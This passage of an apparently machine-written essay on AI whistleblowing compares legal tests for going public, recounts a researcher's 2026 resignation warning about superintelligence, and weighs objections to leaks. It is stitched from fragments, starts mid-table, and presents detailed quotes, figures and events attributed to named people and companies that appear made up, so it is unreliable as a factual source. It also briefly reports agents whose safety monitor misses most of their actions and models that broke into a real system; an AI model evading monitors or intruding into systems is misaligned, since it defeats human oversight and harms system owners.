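| **Davis** | She has a duty to do so before 20 April | Her own software would help the company run the test |

In Europe she would have to rely on the emergency exception, because the ordinary route does not open until about six weeks after the test starts. She could argue that agents trained to attack networks are an imminent danger when almost nobody is watching them. The Hugging Face breach makes that argument more believable than it would have been a year earlier, but a court might answer that the breach injured nobody.

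The tests also differ if the regulator acts. Suppose it writes on 10 April that it will inspect the monitoring software before the test. A UK tribunal would probably then think it unreasonable for her to go to the press on 12 April. Under Article 15, she would have to show that the danger couldn't wait for the inspection. In Saunders's example, though, Eve considers only whether the company has answered, and it still hasn't done so properly. The UK approach is better here because people report to several recipients so that one can succeed when the others fail.

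De George and Davis disagree most about the engineer's colleagues. If someone in the billing department saw the same records, De George would treat that person and the engineer alike, whereas Davis would assign the duty only to the engineer.

She has two weeks between the company's reply and the test. She would best use the first week to ask the regulator and the independent recipient whether either will step in before 20 April. If neither will, she could tell a reporter when the test starts and that the monitor misses nine-tenths of the agents' actions. She should leave out how the monitor works and how an agent might avoid it.

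### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Most public warnings from AI staff reveal far less than that. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, "and gambling with our lives".

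Calcalistech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes most of the posts. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but believed they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wrote that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable, and asked other researchers to speak up.

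None of this describes how a model works, an unpublished test result or a planned launch. He came closest to disclosing confidential information when he said that executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately", a remark reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). He later told WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). A broad confidentiality clause could cover both remarks, since they report private conversations. But he named nobody, and the fear was already public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%.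 More than 1,300 staff at leading AI companies had also signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

Coxon therefore needed only the open letter's first principle, which protects criticism, and at most its third, which covers confidential information that isn't a trade secret. He didn't need the fourth, so he didn't have to wait for a process to fail before going public. California law may also protect current employees who make this kind of appeal, because it forbids employers to control their staff's political activities. That protection would be much less certain for someone who supported the appeal with a leaked document.

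Coxon revealed so little that outsiders also had little to check. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners. Gonzales reports that Coxon considered Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. So his claim that neither company was acting responsibly was a judgement about the race and not an allegation of misconduct. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and not on safety. He left before receiving any Anthropic shares and said he no longer gained from talking up the company, but he still held shares in OpenAI.

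His colleagues' responses made the warning more credible. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence reliably do what people intend. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) observed that Hubinger's reply was "not a leak" but a description of the state of the work by the person responsible for it. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that senior staff were more worried than junior ones.

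paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post, counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post within five days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, his post reached 6 million. The blogger credits the difference to the staff who confirmed what Coxon said. That is plausible, but the summer's hacks had already alarmed people, and the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted.

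Coxon might have persuaded some colleagues by staying to argue from the inside, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World suggested he should, but no hotline could have given him what he was asking for. An internal report is most useful when managers learn something new from it, and Anthropic's leaders already knew about the danger he described. The company's published channel accepted only reports that the company had broken its own safety framework, which he didn't allege. He was in much the same position as Halet, who objected to his firm's ordinary business.

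### How Anthropic, Congress and New York responded

Anthropic did not immediately answer questions from the Associated Press, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). It told WIRED that it had always acknowledged AI's dangers as well as its benefits. There is no sign that it threatened Coxon or punished Hubinger and Marks for agreeing with him. Within days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI's rapid progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. According to paddo, he also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But in an essay published the day before, he wrote that slowing down did not mean halting model training.

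Anthropic's response to Coxon was about as tolerant as the signatories of the open letter could have asked for. But he was easy to tolerate, since he revealed nothing valuable and preferred Anthropic to its main rival. His case is little evidence of how the company would treat someone who published a failed safety test.

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI staff. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was preparing with Senate Majority Leader John Thune. The bill didn't start with Coxon, since Thune had said in July that he had been working on it for some time.

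*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists other proposals, none of which would protect whistleblowers: a "kill switch" in every AI system, a pause on advanced AI, a special session and a select committee. House Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House planned to sit for only four more days before the November elections. The senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them. A specific allegation might have persuaded this lawmaker more, but it would probably have required confidential evidence.

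New York City's council speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to testify on 5 October. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were to send representatives. Three of them agreed only after Menin's office warned of subpoenas, and the council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit. Unlike a post on X, a hearing like this can make a company answer an insider's claims in public.

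One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation. Coxon would have earned nothing under it, because he reported no violation.

### Objections to a last resort

The most serious objection is that a leak can spread dangerous knowledge. Saunders's reading of the fourth principle would let an employee publish prompts that get a model to explain how to build a weapon if the reporting process has failed, even though that failure doesn't make publishing them safer. A better rule would let the employee reveal that the model gives such help and that the company knew, but would restrict the prompts to people able to handle them safely.

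Companies can also object that one mistaken person can make the decision for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose 20 employees know a secret that ought to stay private, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If they decide independently, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them will publish it, and the others can't undo that. If an independent recipient had to agree first, and wrongly approved one in ten such disclosures, the chance would fall to about 6%.

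Like a whistleblower who goes public, a few executives can act for everyone when they approve a dangerous test, and people outside the company have no way to stop them. There is good reason to require a second opinion before anyone, whether whistleblower or executive, takes a step that others can't reverse.

Finally, a company that fears leaks may tell its staff less. Engineers who see only their part of a project will make worse decisions and notice fewer dangers. At OpenAI, different teams saw different signs of the Hugging Face breach, and stricter secrecy would have made it even harder to connect them. This harm would be greatest at a company where employees leaked whenever they disagreed.

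The signatories can reply that a credible last resort makes internal channels work better. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining can credibly threaten to leave. The prospect of public disclosure could have a similar effect. Suppose fixing a problem would cost a company $5 million in delays, and a newspaper story about it would cost $50 million. A company that cares only about money would fix the problem if it thought the chance of a story was above 10%. But the threat works only if fixing the problem prevents the story. If employees would go to the press whatever the company did, it would have no reason to listen to them and a strong reason to hide things from them. The threat therefore depends on employees going public only after other processes have failed, and staff who ignore this condition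 weaken the position of those who follow it.

There is little direct evidence on how strong this effect is, but one recent episode fits it. Gonzales recounts that in August 2026, while assembling records to share with the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which its models had broken into a real system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and said it found nothing else as serious. It had a reason to look harder because somebody outside was going to read the records, although in this case it had chosen to share them.

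British experience also counts against the most alarming predictions. The UK Act has protected some disclosures to the press since 1999, and Google DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, became one of the world's leading AI companies under it. The Act may have caused some leaks and caution, but it has not stopped a company from keeping its important secrets.

An AI company could adopt a narrower version of the same idea. It could let the independent recipient decide whether the company's process had failed and which facts an employee might publish, and promise not to punish anyone who followed that decision. To stop the recipient from burying a concern, the company could treat the process as having failed if the recipient did not rule within 14 days or before the dangerous test or launch, whichever came first.
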